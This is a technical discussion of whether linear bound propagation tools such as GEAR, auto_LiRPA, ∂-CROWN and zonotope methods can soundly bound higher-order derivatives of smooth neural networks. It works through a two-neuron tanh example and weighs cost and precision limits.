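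*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that backward substitution gives a valid bound on any computation graph if the linear bounds at each step hold over that step's range of inputs. The proof does not depend on what the graph computes, so it applies to a network's output and to its derivatives of every order.

auto_LiRPA comes closest to a ready-made tool for this. Users write only the forward computation, and the library derives the bounds, much as PyTorch derives gradients. Its documented support for "higher-order" graphs covers first derivatives, but the test by Eiras and colleagues on Burgers' equation shows that the proposal already works at order two. ∂-CROWN, a method designed for that order, got a much tighter bound in the same time.

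### GEAR: linear bounds for general formulas

GEAR is a global optimisation program that looks for the smallest value of a function over a box, subject to constraints, and tries to prove that no permitted point gives a smaller one. Zhou and colleagues built it on auto_LiRPA, with new or tighter linear bounds for products, quotients, powers, exponentials, logarithms and square roots. These operations, together with those auto_LiRPA already handles, are enough to write out derivatives of any order for tanh, sigmoid and softplus networks. But GEAR computes derivatives only to search for good points and does not bound the derivatives themselves. It was tested on standard optimisation problems.

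Network derivatives contain many products, so GEAR's handling of products matters most here. A McCormick envelope has two lower planes. By default, auto_LiRPA always uses the same one, while GEAR uses whichever has the higher minimum over the rectangle. For ab with a in [−5, −1] and b in [−5, −2], the two planes have minima of −10 and 2, and the true minimum of the product is 2.

GEAR solved 421 of 505 problems within three minutes each. Gurobi, the best of six established solvers in the comparison, solved 401. Linear bound propagation accounts for only part of GEAR's result. In a test that added GEAR's components one group at a time, propagation with a simple search solved none of the problems, and adding preprocessing and other methods that run on the CPU raised the total to 219. GEAR also solved 22 problems that neither Gurobi nor the open-source solver SCIP solved. Twelve of these depended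 on techniques for problems with a special structure, and only four on GEAR's more general bounds. In the other six, a competitor's answer violated a constraint, usually by a tiny amount.

The results are only partly encouraging for network derivatives. GEAR solved 182 of the 183 problems with the fewest variables (about five at most), and 131 of the 147 that contain exponentials, logarithms, square roots or trigonometric functions. Physics-informed networks resemble these problems because they have two to four inputs and consist of nested smooth functions.

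But GEAR did badly on large problems with many products. Gurobi or SCIP solved 18 problems that GEAR did not, and 16 of these were polynomial problems of this type. On most of them, GEAR's linear bounds closed less than 1% of the gap left by its other methods. The Burgers network has 160 hidden neurons, and its second-order residual contains roughly 800 products. However, all 18 problems had more than five variables, and splitting the input box is much easier with only two variables.

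### A small example at three orders

The function g(x) = tanh(2 tanh x) on [−0.5, 0.5] is a network with two neurons. Let y = 2 tanh x be the input of the outer neuron and let σ be tanh. Then

g′ = σ′(y) · y′,

g″ = σ″(y) · (y′)² + σ′(y) · y″.

Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of g′. The factor σ′(y) lies in [0.47, 1] and y′ lies in [1.57, 2], so their product lies in [0.74, 2]. Both factors are largest at x = 0 and smallest at the two ends of the input interval, so g′ reaches both bounds.

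The factors of g″ are largest at different points:

| Factor | Largest size | Where |
|---|---|---|
| σ″(y) | 0.770 | x = ±0.34 |
| (y′)² | 4 | x = 0 |
| σ′(y) | 1 | x = 0 |
| y″ | 1.454 | x = ±0.5 |

Interval arithmetic combines all four maxima and gives |g″| ≤ 0.770 × 4 + 1 × 1.454 = 4.53. The true maximum of |g″| is 3.33, at about x = ±0.29.

The same calculation for the third derivative gives the last row of this table:

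| Order | True range | Intervals | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.74, 2] | [0.74, 2] | 1.00 |
| 2 | [−3.33, 3.33] | [−4.53, 4.53] | 1.36 |
| 3 | [−20, 6.3] | [−26.7, 10.6] | 1.42 |

The ratio rises only slightly from order two to order three, but this example favors intervals because the ranges of y′, y″ and y‴ are exact when there is only one neuron before the last. A third neuron would receive ranges that are already too wide and would widen them further.

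Linear bounds do much better at order two. On [0, 0.5], write −g″ as ab + cd, where a = −σ″(y), b = (y′)², c = σ′(y) and d = −y″. All four are at least zero, and these McCormick planes are sound:

ab ≤ 2.474a + 0.770b − 1.904,

cd ≤ 1.454c + 0.470d − 0.683.

Each factor also lies below a line in x: a ≤ 0.467 + 1.019x, b ≤ 4.306 − 3.05x, c ≤ 1.076 − 1.06x and d ≤ 0.197 + 2.907x. When we substitute these lines, the slopes almost exactly cancel, leaving −g″ ≤ 3.54. Since g″ is odd, the same bound holds on the other half. Intervals still give 4.53 on each half. A real program would build each line in several steps and get a slightly looser bound.

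The result depends on the choice of planes. With the other two upper planes, ab ≤ 4a and cd ≤ d, no choice of lines can give a bound below 4.32. GEAR's rule does not distinguish between the planes here, because both planes for ab have a maximum of 3.08 over the rectangle and both for cd have a maximum of 1.454. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is only locally optimal and that the best choice for the whole formula can differ. Searching over weighted averages of the planes, as α-CROWN searches over slopes, would find the better pair.

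### Missing software: lines for each activation derivative

Each new order of derivative doesn't require new mathematics, although ∂-CROWN needed hand-derived lines for each derivative of tanh. Every derivative of tanh is a polynomial in tanh, and differentiating that polynomial with respect to tanh, then multiplying the result by 1 − tanh², gives the next derivative. A program can repeat this step as often as necessary and bound the result with existing rules for products.

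A program loses precision if it bounds σ″ = −2 tanh(y)(1 − tanh²(y)) one factor at a time. It gets a limit of 1.46 on the outer neuron's σ″ instead of 0.770, and bounding both neurons' σ″ this way raises the interval bound on g″ from 4.53 to 7.67.

One remedy is to narrow the bound using known facts about the derivative, such as that the odd-order derivatives of 1/x are always negative. The construction of Laurel and colleagues includes this as an optional step. They left it out of their zonotope version because the available techniques took extra time without improving precision.

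A second remedy is to fit lines to the whole curve automatically, which the shifting recipe of Kern and colleagues could do. A program could also compute the lines in advance. GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method of Shi and colleagues, already stores splitting points in a table, and a similar table could hold lines for σ‴ or σ⁗. Unlike a poor splitting point, which only wastes time, an invalid line would make the proof wrong, so the program would have to use lines stored for a range that fully contains the actual one.

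### Cost: more products and larger arrays

The number of products grows with the order, but not very quickly if we differentiate only with respect to one input. Each neuron then needs 12 products for the fourth derivative, twice as many as for the third. The first four orders together take 22 products per neuron, compared with 4 for the first two.

With a shortcut like ∂-CROWN's, bounding fourth-order derivatives would take about five or six times as long as bounding second-order ones. With full backward substitution, it would take about 30 times as long, because the work grows roughly with the square of the number of operations. Either increase is manageable for a small network, but a verifier may have to repeat the computation for millions of boxes.

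Derivative graphs also make some splits more effective. The same y feeds σ, σ′, σ″ and so on, so narrowing its range tightens the bounds on all of them. GenBaB can already use this because it splits the shared input instead of treating each function separately. It chooses the splitting point that minimizes the total area between the bounding lines of all the functions that use the input. Shi and colleagues developed this for networks with memory, where one value can feed both a product and a tanh.

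The size of the derivative arrays is a more serious problem. With n inputs, the full array of k-th derivatives has n^k entries. For a 784-pixel image, that is 482 million entries at order three, of which about 81 million are distinct.

Most applications need only a few of these entries. The heat equation in three space dimensions, for example, uses three second derivatives and one first derivative. When all the differentiations are with respect to one input, only k + 1 of the 2^k components that Laurel and colleagues carry for each variable are different, so order four needs 5 components instead of 16. The full array matters when a property involves every direction at once, such as a bound on the norm of the third derivatives of an image classifier. No relaxation makes that array smaller, but a method that bounds only its norm, such as HiTaB, avoids writing it out.

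### Principle: kinks and exact answers

Some activation functions do not have the required derivatives. ReLU stops at order one because its slope jumps at zero. The ELU function, which equals x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 for negative ones, goes one order further because its slope is continuous, but its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at zero.

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function does not fully avoid the problem. The softplus log(1 + e^(ax))/a approaches the ReLU as a grows. With a = 100 it is never more than 0.007 away from the ReLU, but its second derivative reaches 25 and its third reaches 962, and correct bounds on them must be at least that large. Higher derivatives therefore become less useful as the smooth network gets closer to the original.

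For smooth networks, the remaining fundamental limits are NP-hardness and the precision lost by relaxing one operation at a time. Both already exist at order zero. Higher orders involve more operations, so precision can be lost in more places, but they add no new kind of barrier.

Splitting the input box into smaller boxes closes the gap between the bounds for smooth networks at any fixed derivative order. For most smooth operations, the gap between the lower and upper lines shrinks with the square of the input range's width. Zhou and colleagues caution that this does not prove the same rate for every graph. For the square root on [0, β], their lines are √β/4 apart, so making the interval four times narrower only halves the gap. The derivatives of tanh have no singularity like the square root's at 0, so their gaps do shrink with the square of the width. However, the number of boxes grows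 exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Whether zonotopes already solve the problem

On one reading, Laurel and colleagues achieved any-order linear bound propagation in 2022, because their construction gives sound linear bounds for any order the user chooses. They also explain how to use DeepPoly in place of zonotopes, citing existing linear bounds for products and quotients. In their experiment, their method's advantage over intervals did not shrink from order one to order two.

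The argument against this reading is that a sound procedure for every order is not enough. Interval methods met that requirement decades ago. Laurel and colleagues cite interval software from 1996, by Bendtsen and Stauning, that bounds the higher derivatives needed to solve differential equations, and a 2021 thesis by Deussen that uses interval bounds up to order three. Linear bounds are useful because they are tight enough to prove properties that intervals cannot.

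There is little evidence on tightness. The only second-order experiment used a small network and compared the zonotopes with intervals, not with the true range. In a two-neuron illustration, Laurel and colleagues observed that the bounds were slightly looser for second derivatives than for first, because the longer computation compounds the error. Nobody has reported how quickly the bounds loosen at orders three and four. Laurel and colleagues' general formula for softplus derivatives is wrong as printed, which suggests that the higher orders have had little testing.

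The second reading fits the evidence better. The zonotope construction shows that linear bounds on derivatives of any order are possible for smooth networks, without a new soundness proof for each order. It does not yet show that the bounds are useful above order two, or at order two on networks as large as those ∂-CROWN can handle.
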